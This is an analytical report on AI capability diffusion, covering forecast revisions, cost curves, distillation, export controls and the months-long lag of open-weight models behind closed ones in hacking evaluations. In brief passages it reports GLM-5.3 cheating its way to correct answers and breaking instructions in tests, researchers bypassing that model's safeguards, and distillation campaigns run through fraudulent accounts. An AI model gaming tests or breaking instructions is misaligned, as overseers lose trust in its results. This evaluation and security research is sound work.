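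Sarma and colleagues compare the large 2022 survey of AI researchers with the 2023 one, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The forecast for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so respondents had new evidence, and one big revision doesn't prove that they had been slow to update. Sarma and colleagues also note that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the revision for machines outperforming people.

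During 2025, members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved their median dates for AGI two to four years later. In spring 2026 they moved them about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (An automated coder is an AI so useful that its developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.) The group later moved its dates slightly earlier again. It also clarified that the dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically possible, without any government slowing it down, so they are not quite comparable with ordinary forecasts.

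Changing direction like this is what one would expect from people who respond to evidence. The group's own scenario was too fast, so not every forecast has been too slow. In spring 2026 the group estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, and it later raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, a year of the scenario takes 16 months. That is impressive for such a dramatic forecast, although the group chose the measures and did the assessment itself.

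*AI 2027* made its biggest errors about events outside AI labs. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. It also overestimated how many people would come to see AI as a major public problem, as did respondents to the 2025 survey.

### Correcting a forecast

The sensible correction is to shift recent capability forecasts towards faster progress and widen their ranges. The size of the shift depends on how much independent evidence of bias there is. To illustrate the calculation with invented figures, suppose that before the tournament results, a planner saw an 80% chance that superforecasters were well calibrated about AI and a 20% chance that their odds for rapid progress were ten times too low.

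An event that superforecasters put at 9.7% would have about a 52% chance if their odds were ten times too low. After one such event happens,

chance of bias = (0.2 × 0.52) / (0.2 × 0.52 + 0.8 × 0.097) ≈ 57%

The planner should then treat the superforecasters' next 10% forecast as roughly 34%. Four independent surprises would make bias more than 99% likely and raise the corrected forecast to about 52%, so counting one surprise four times would make the correction much too large.

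The same adjustment doesn't suit every forecast. Respondents to the 2025 survey already expected rapid progress, and their forecasts needed little correction on most benchmarks, while the AI Futures Project's original scenario needed slowing down. Forecasters who have learned from earlier misses may also have made the correction already. A planner should check when a forecast was made, which models the forecasters had seen, and how accurate the same group's last forecasts were.

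When a quantity has followed a clear trend, planners can use it to decide how far to revise a forecast. In May 2026, a planner with LEAP's 3.4-hour forecast could have started from the new figure of 3.1 hours and applied the two doubling times METR had published, seven months and 131 days. These give an 80% horizon of about 6.7 to 10.9 hours by the end of the year. A sensible range would be wider, because growth might have stalled or sped up again. Its lower end couldn't be below 3.1 hours unless METR revised its measurements, because the question was about the best result so far.

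The record doesn't support a similar shift for economic or social effects, each of which needs its own evidence. In the same survey, forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern, so moving both forecasts towards "faster" would have improved the revenue forecast but made the public concern forecast worse.

Mayland gave AI about twice the panel's chance of success on the Millennium problems by 2030, but he was far more cautious than the panel about self-driving cars. Self-driving cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Mayland assumed that their share would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027, while the median expert forecast 7.3%, which requires the share to triple every year. Mayland expects the technology to keep improving, but thinks companies will still have to expand city by city and satisfy one regulator after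 another.

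## Why do frontier capabilities spread?

A trained AI model is a set of files, which anyone who has them can copy. Developers who can't get the files can train their own model to match it, and this gets cheaper every year.

### Two opposite cost curves

The best models cost more and more to train, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Yet two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Similarly, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

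Cheaper hardware explains a small part of why frontier capabilities spread. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

Better algorithms and training data matter much more. Anson Ho guesses in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that these improvements cut the computing needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho thinks a lot of this comes from data, because developers have replaced raw web pages with heavily filtered and often machine-written text.

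Followers also save money because they know that the goal is reachable and often roughly how to reach it, so they can avoid some of the failed experiments that the first developer paid for. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho, describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But followers' knowledge is incomplete, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs.

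### From $100 million to $1 million

If the cost of a fixed capability halves every h months, then after t months

cost(t) = starting cost × 2^(−t/h)

If the cost of a training run falls tenfold each year, it halves about every 3.6 months (h = 12/log₂10). A run that costs $100 million today would then cost $10 million in a year and $1 million in two.

To convert cost into a number of actors, we need to know how many can afford each price. In the table, we assume that a tenfold fall in cost lets ten times as many actors pay for the run.

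| Yearly fall in computing needed | Halving time | Cost after two years | Ten times as many actors | A hundred times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (low end of Ho's interval) | 12 months | $25 million | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Threefold (an older estimate) | 7.6 months | $11 million | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Tenfold (Ho's best guess) | 3.6 months | $1 million | 1 year | 2 years |
| Fiftyfold (high end of Ho's interval) | 2.1 months | $40,000 | 7 months | 14 months |

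Cheaper hardware would shorten these times slightly. In the tenfold case, the hundredfold increase would come after about 21 months instead of 24.

Other costs could make these times much longer. Suppose the project also needs $5 million for staff, data and failed experiments, and that this cost doesn't fall. The total cost then takes about 15 months to fall to a tenth of its original level and never falls to a hundredth. The tenfold increase therefore looks plausible within one to three years, but the hundredfold increase also requires the know-how to become cheap.

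Nobody knows the halving time well. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a 16-fold or 60-fold gain per year from the same data, depending on how it averaged the results. Ho uses an extreme example to show how small samples can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models would give an absurd 244-million-fold gain in a year.

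The fall may also slow as the required compute budget shrinks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the modern Transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one, the LSTM, in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. These runs were far smaller than those used to train real models. If the pattern holds, though, some of the measured progress came from larger compute budgets, and developers with small budgets will get less of it.

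### More actors can catch up while the leaders pull ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two results of growing efficiency. More actors can reach a given level of performance (the *access effect*), and each actor can reach a higher level for the same money (the *performance effect*).

Suppose one company spends $1 billion on a training run, another spends $1 million, and efficiency rises tenfold a year for both. After three years, the smaller company can match what the larger one could do at the start. By then, $1 billion buys as much effective computing as $1 trillion would have bought originally, so the larger company still has a thousand times as much as its rival.

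The leaders' advantage can grow even faster than this, because they have also increased their spending and kept some of their discoveries secret. Their advantage shrinks when a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program would add little. Hacking a hospital's unpatched software may have a similar ceiling, because a model that breaks in every time can't do much better. But if the hospital's defenders use the best available AI, how the attackers' AI compares with theirs matters again.

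### How capabilities reach other people

Most people who get a frontier capability do so without training a model. The quickest way is through a paid service, which can give customers access on the day of release. Developers can't always control who uses the service. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers who get around this restriction, including one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

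Open-weight releases depend on decisions by a few companies, and those decisions often change. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that Meta should release open models, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Baidu moved from closed models toward open ones after DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released R1 openly. If the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, access would spread more slowly even if their models kept improving.

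Rival labs can also replicate an advance. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead, others work out the key idea, and the gap closes until the next jump. Reasoning models followed this pattern. OpenAI released the first, o1, and several labs had their own within months. Ho points out that even a rival that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a copy.

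People who change jobs take knowledge with them. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that this had become the main way efficiency improvements spread, because frontier developers had stopped publishing the details. But researchers also move to frontier developers, and the richest labs can pay the most. Ho estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

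Anyone who stole a model's weights would not have to train one themselves. The likely thieves include competitors, states and major terrorist groups. A state that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so theft could give one dangerous actor access long before everyone else.

Finally, small models bring older frontier capabilities to ordinary computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less (*Open-weight models*). Training such a model takes far more computing power than running it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if a single consumer chip could ever train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments probably could not control AI through computing power.

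### Training on another model's answers

*Distillation* means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In the original method, the student learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. If these probabilities are p(w) for the teacher and q(w) for the student, training minimises

−Σ p(w) log q(w)

A paid service doesn't normally reveal all these probabilities, so a rival sees only the word the teacher produced and minimises −log q(w) for that word. The average of −log q(w) over many samples approaches the sum above, so a rival can make up for the hidden probabilities by collecting more answers.

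*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Distillation isn't illegal, and developers everywhere use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models.

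Distillation works less well as the student gets smaller. Ho compares R1 with students trained on its answers. The sizes below are in active parameters, the ones a model uses for each word it produces.

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
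| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

### How much do followers depend on distillation?

Ho reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing and uses it equally well, it will catch up with the leader's present model after

delay = h × log₂10

If the computing needed to match a given capability halves every 3.6 months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing will match it after 12 months. Yet the best open-weight models have recently trailed by only about four to seven months. Distillation could explain the difference. If it made the follower's computing go three times as far, the delay would be 3.6 × log₂(10/3), or about 6.3 months. But a halving time of 2.1 months would give a delay of seven months without any distillation,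 so the size of the lag can't show whether distillation is responsible.

Anthropic argues that followers' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that it valued the data. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed.

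Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, takes a similar view in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. But MiniMax and Moonshot may have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which could have helped them considerably. One of Olmo 3's main training sets had 20 billion.

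Much of the disagreement is about which stage of training matters most. Distilled answers help early on, when a model first learns how to approach a kind of task. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries many problems and training rewards its successful attempts. The model must generate these attempts itself, so a rival's answers can't replace them. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, attributes the real leaps in capability to this later stage. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, adds that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out too early to have learned much from Claude Fable 5.

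None of these sources is neutral. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and Lambert and Beren have both used distillation in their own work.

The newest evidence is mixed on how much the spread depends on distillation. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is behind schedule, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said a new design let it match models about three to four times its size. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 at hacking, even though Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos 5, so Moonshot presumably couldn't collect many of its answers. Kimi may have learned from other American models instead.

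I find Ho's estimate the most convincing. Ho estimates that distillation reduces the computing followers need several-fold, but probably not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. If so, blocking distillation would delay followers by some months, and they could still rely on their own reinforcement learning and engineering. A long period of effective safeguards would test this, but new American chip restrictions took effect in November 2026, so it will be hard to tell whether the safeguards or the restrictions caused any slowdown.

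### Published models can keep improving

A model can become more capable after its release. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe three ways to get more from the same model: more computing power at run time, better tools and software around it, and special assets such as classified data.

An attacker with more computing power can make more attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed AISI's small simulated attack in three of ten tries. If each try independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A real network's defenders might notice the failures, but an attacker can make unlimited attempts on a private copy of the same software.

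Small models can gain a lot in this way. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that repeatedly combines a model's own attempts at an answer. With it, a four-billion-parameter model performed about as well as OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini.

Better software around a model can add new abilities too. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Anthropic's coding tool. Such systems take skill to design, but others can easily copy a published design.

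An open-weight model that can't carry out a particular attack today might therefore be able to next year, with the same weights. The hospital can't assume that its risk won't rise before the next model is released.

### What slows the spread

Secrecy makes replication harder. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Developers also hide their models' full reasoning, which is the most useful material for distillation. Restricting a model to selected customers makes replication harder still, because outsiders cannot use the model or easily collect its answers. Rivals can still develop the same capability independently.

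Large models are also expensive to run. GLM-5.5 will have roughly three trillion parameters, and at one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 94 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes apiece. That is too much for a home computer, but a criminal can rent data-centre chips by the hour. Running costs are falling too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that better algorithms alone were cutting the computing needed to run models at a given level of performance about threefold a year.

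Export controls act mainly on the companies that train large models. The US already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to close this gap. Data centres now need a licence to use such chips to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies.

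If such controls cut a follower's computing by a factor of k, they delay it by roughly h × log₂k, where h is the halving time. With a halving time of 3.6 months, halving the follower's computing delays it by 3.6 months, and cutting it by 90% delays it by a year. If efficiency only doubles each year, the same cuts cause delays of one year and 3.3 years. In either case, the controls only delay the capability unless they keep tightening as the computing it needs falls.

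Moonshot itself expects a similar delay. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that it usually leaves six months between major releases, and that this could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Chip controls might therefore delay the training of a dangerous open-weight model, although Toner is right that they can't stop people from running one on a few chips in a basement. They also don't affect models that are already public, so attackers can keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro against the hospital however long its successor takes.

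## How far behind are openly available models?

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on a general index of AI capabilities 64 days earlier. On AISI's hacking tests, Kimi matched Mythos 5, which was already about five months old. Both figures can be right because a model's lag can differ widely between skills.

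### How to measure a lag

An evaluator first picks a level of capability, then subtracts one release date from another:

lag = date of the first open-weight match − date of the first closed model at that level

One example is GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. AISI gave it 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty, from tasks for technically minded beginners to those for experts. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, so the lag was 131 days, or 4.3 months.

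Other tests of GLM-5.2 gave different results. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it on science, mathematics and software as well as hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as good as Opus 4.6 at hacking but only about as good as GPT-5.2 overall. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

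| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding comparison | Better than Opus 4.7 (16 April 2026) | Under 2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's benchmarks overall | GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025) | 6.1 months |
| AISI's simulated network | Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 6.7 months |

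The lag also depends on when the evaluator measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release, but by 3 December the level it had matched was 93 days old. If the next open-weight leader arrives 100 days after Kimi, the lag will have grown to 164 days and averaged 114 over those 100 days. So an average over time will be longer than the lag at release, even for the same models.

### The main estimates

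Epoch AI estimated the general lag in October 2025 using the ECI, its combined score for many benchmarks. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated that estimate in May 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, uses Epoch's hacking-only version of the index to place Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

A separate comparison used 17 benchmarks, nine of them public and eight private, with questions that are not openly available. It split most benchmarks into score levels five percentage points apart and measured how long open-weight models took to reach each level after closed models did, which gave about 110 lags.

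Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's time horizons. It found that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models could. Since it estimated that the closed models' horizon doubled every 5.5 months, the lag was

5.5 × log₂1.74 ≈ 4.4 months

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability (ECI) | 3 months |
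| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General capability (ECI) | 4 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison, public tests | Various skills | 4–6 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison, private tests | Various skills | 8–10 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
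| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | General capability | 2.1 months |

### Why they differ

Developers can train for public tests, either by building practice tasks that closely resemble them or through contamination, where test questions end up in the training data. CAISI's results suggest that this can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Claude Mythos Preview 90%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 80%.

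Part of that contrast arises because the public test is easier and scores bunch together as they approach 100%. Comparing odds (the passing share divided by the failing share) reduces this problem. Mythos Preview's odds were 2.8 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5.6 times on the private one, so the private gap is still larger. But training for the test may not explain all of the remaining difference, because rewriting a whole program is a different task from fixing a bug.

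Closed developers can do the same, so private tests would show a longer lag only if open-weight developers do more of it or gain more from it. That's plausible, because the big closed companies can learn from the real work of more paying customers. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on a set of benchmarks chosen by SemiAnalysis, but SemiAnalysis staff still preferred Fable for their daily work.

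To keep their questions private, some testers run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can make a model perform worse than it should. The eight-to-ten-month figure may therefore be somewhat too high.

The gap also tends to be larger on long tasks than on short ones. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a frontier model at hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

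Converting scores into dates adds another source of error. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI. That was 1.6 points above GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old, and 3.7 points below Opus 4.6, which was about two and a half months old. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi's score, 148.4 to 159.3, includes both models' scores. Other models on the index probably share much of this uncertainty, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the interval suggests. Still, a lag estimated from one model could easily be wrong by a month or two.

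All these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's release, though its developer has had it for longer. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for 218 days between the end of training and its release. The release date is a sensible starting point for the hospital, because hardly anyone outside the company could have used the model earlier. A government that wants to know how long a capability has existed anywhere would need to add the months the developer had it before release.

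### The newest jumps are missing from the average

Nobody can calculate the lag for a capability level until an open-weight model has matched it. An average of known lags therefore leaves out every level that open-weight models haven't matched yet, including those reached in the most recent jumps.

Suppose that open-weight models matched four levels after 4, 5, 5 and 6 months, and that a fifth remains unmatched after nine. The four known lags average five months, but the fifth will be more than nine, so the average of all five must be more than 5.8 months.

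Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some of the patients are still alive. A simple correction adds up all the waiting time, including the unfinished wait, and divides by the number of finished ones:

estimated average lag = (4 + 5 + 5 + 6 + 9) / 4 = 7.25 months

This formula assumes that a match is equally likely in every month. That is unrealistic just after a release, because rivals need time to train a model, so 7.25 is only a rough figure. But it shows that a single level can add a lot to the estimate if it goes unmatched for a long time.

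An opposite bias makes the measured lag too long. The first closed model to pass a level may have had a lucky run on the test, which would make the closed date too early. Evaluators also usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, so a lucky early pass is more likely among closed models.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest improvements in hacking that AISI had ever seen. No open-weight model AISI had tested had caught up with them by July, when it published its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag. AISI warned that the estimate did not predict whether future open-weight models would catch up.

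### Have open-weight models matched Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step cyberattack test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that it finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps. The best American models by then averaged 28.5. The gap is larger than it looks because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3 also failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 tasks on Chrome's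 JavaScript engine, while the best closed models succeeded in 20 on average.

Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind on the general index. But on The Last Ones, a cyberattack test, Kimi K3 was about level with Opus 4.6, which was almost six months old when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. A hospital that relied on the general figure would have overestimated how advanced attackers' tools were.

GLM-5.3, which followed in August, is harder to judge. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits (programs that use a security flaw to break in) without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, so it isn't neutral.

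Independent tests also found that GLM-5.3 was good at hacking. Epoch AI used it to attack flaws in Firefox whose fixes were already public but hadn't yet reached users. The model produced working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, recorded successful multistage attacks, although the model broke its instructions in separate tests. These results don't establish that GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos Preview.

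Barry's estimate of six to seven months doesn't settle the matter either, because the result depends on the starting date. Counting back from mid-October, when the estimate was published, gives mid-March to mid-April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting back from late August, when GLM-5.3's weights were released, gives late January to late February, when Opus 4.6 was new.

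The evidence for Kimi K3.1 Pro is better. It matched Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, so it had presumably caught up with Mythos Preview too. The lag was about 4.7 months if GLM-5.3 was the first to match Mythos Preview, or 6.9 months if Kimi K3.1 Pro was.

Open-weight models therefore took about as long to match the April jump as they had taken to match earlier, smaller improvements. The OpenAI models that completed AISI's hardest range are now ahead of open-weight models in the same way, and nobody knows yet how long they will stay ahead.

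### Developers can lengthen the lag

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners tested the model during the delay, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for a delay (ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

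Two weeks is short compared with a lag of several months, and the delay didn't make the published model safe. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and trained the model to refuse malicious ones, but anyone who runs the weights privately can leave out the screening. Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

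A decision to withhold weights altogether can matter much more. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without publishing its weights. The model scored 155.1 on the ECI, almost the same as Opus 4.6, then two months old. If Meta had published the weights, the general lag would have been about two months instead of the four that Edwards and Emberson measured. Alibaba, long a major publisher of open-weight models, also kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed.

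These decisions can also go the other way. Mozilla notes that in the summer of 2026 a major American laboratory resumed publishing weights, while Washington debated a ban and decided against it. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, now the best American open-weight model. On Raschka's figures, Ergo's level of capability was first reached 177 days before 3 December, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93 days before. So if the leading Chinese companies had stopped publishing weights before Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag might now be up to three months longer, but open-weight models would still be only about half a year behind.

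### Is the lag shrinking?

SemiAnalysis thinks the gap is shrinking. It divides recent AI history into three eras and finds that open-weight models caught up with the first closed model of each new era in about half the time it took in the previous one. They needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis treats as the start of the AI agent era. AISI's figures for the gap in hacking also fell, from 6–10 months to 4–7 months.

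Three eras make a very short trend, and the result depends on which model starts each era. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and did better on SemiAnalysis' own benchmarks. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 is the starting point instead of Opus 4.5, the catch-up time fell from 8.5 months to six, a much smaller improvement.

Extending such trends can give silly answers. In June, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) drew a line through the lags on one popular index and found that they would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin rightly didn't take this seriously. On that date, Raschka found Kimi 93 days behind on a related index from the same company.

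Mozilla's figures also imply that open-weight models will catch up. It estimated that their time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. At those rates they would draw level in about 11 months:

log₂1.74 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 10.7

But METR's latest estimate of the frontier's doubling time is about 3.6 months, which would mean that open-weight models aren't catching up. Costa's audit also found no METR time horizons for its 35 open-weight models, so Mozilla's trend for such models is probably based on very few results.

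There is also evidence that the lag is growing. In the 17-benchmark comparison, it was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew on both public and private tests. But that comparison came before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Epoch's estimate rose from three months to four, which is too small a change to mean much. New chip restrictions and better safeguards against distillation could lengthen the lag, but it's too early to see their effect.

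So far, the case for a stable lag seems strongest. When Dborin repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks instead of one, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka's figures for the lag at release rise and fall without an obvious trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. One would expect this pattern if closed developers repeatedly jump ahead and others catch up.

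The gap in capability can grow even if the lag in months is stable. If time horizons double every d months, the leader's horizon is 2^(lag/d) times the follower's. A five-month lag with a seven-month doubling time gives a ratio of 1.6, while a four-month lag with a 3.6-month doubling time gives 2.2. In the second case, open-weight developers would reach any given level of capability sooner after the leader did, but they would be further behind the current frontier.

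### A range for planning

For hacking, it is reasonable to plan for openly available models to match frontier models in three to twelve months, with about an even chance that they do so within six. This range is a judgement, meant as a rough 80% interval. Measured lags for hacking run from about four to ten months. The range starts a little lower because Moonshot has recently caught up quickly on general tests, and extends further in case developers withhold weights, chip controls tighten or the next jump in capability proves harder to copy than the last one.

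The lag differs for other skills. For routine coding and other work that resembles public tests, two to six months fits the evidence better. For unfamiliar work, the private tests suggest a starting estimate of eight to ten months, and the lag could be longer.

An open-weight model will probably match the best hacking ability of December 2026 sometime between March and December 2027, with about an even chance of doing so by June. The hospital shouldn't count on having until June, because there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that the model will arrive before March.

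## How quickly does access turn into use?

Those dates are for access. Attackers who can run a new model may take months or years to start using it regularly, and so may the people defending the hospital. Past technologies have taken from a few years to almost half a century to go from first use to wide adoption.

### The steps between a capability and its effects

First, a company turns the capability into a product, such as a coding assistant. People then try it, usually on their own and for small jobs. Some organisations change how they work to suit it, and eventually most of the others do the same. Narayanan describes a similar sequence in *AI as Normal Technology*, using AI code editors as an example of a product and people building their own simple apps as an example of early adoption.

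A product can fail at any of these steps. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which examines Kapoor and Narayanan's case for slow change, quotes their example of Epic, a medical records company that built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

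### Electricity took 46 years

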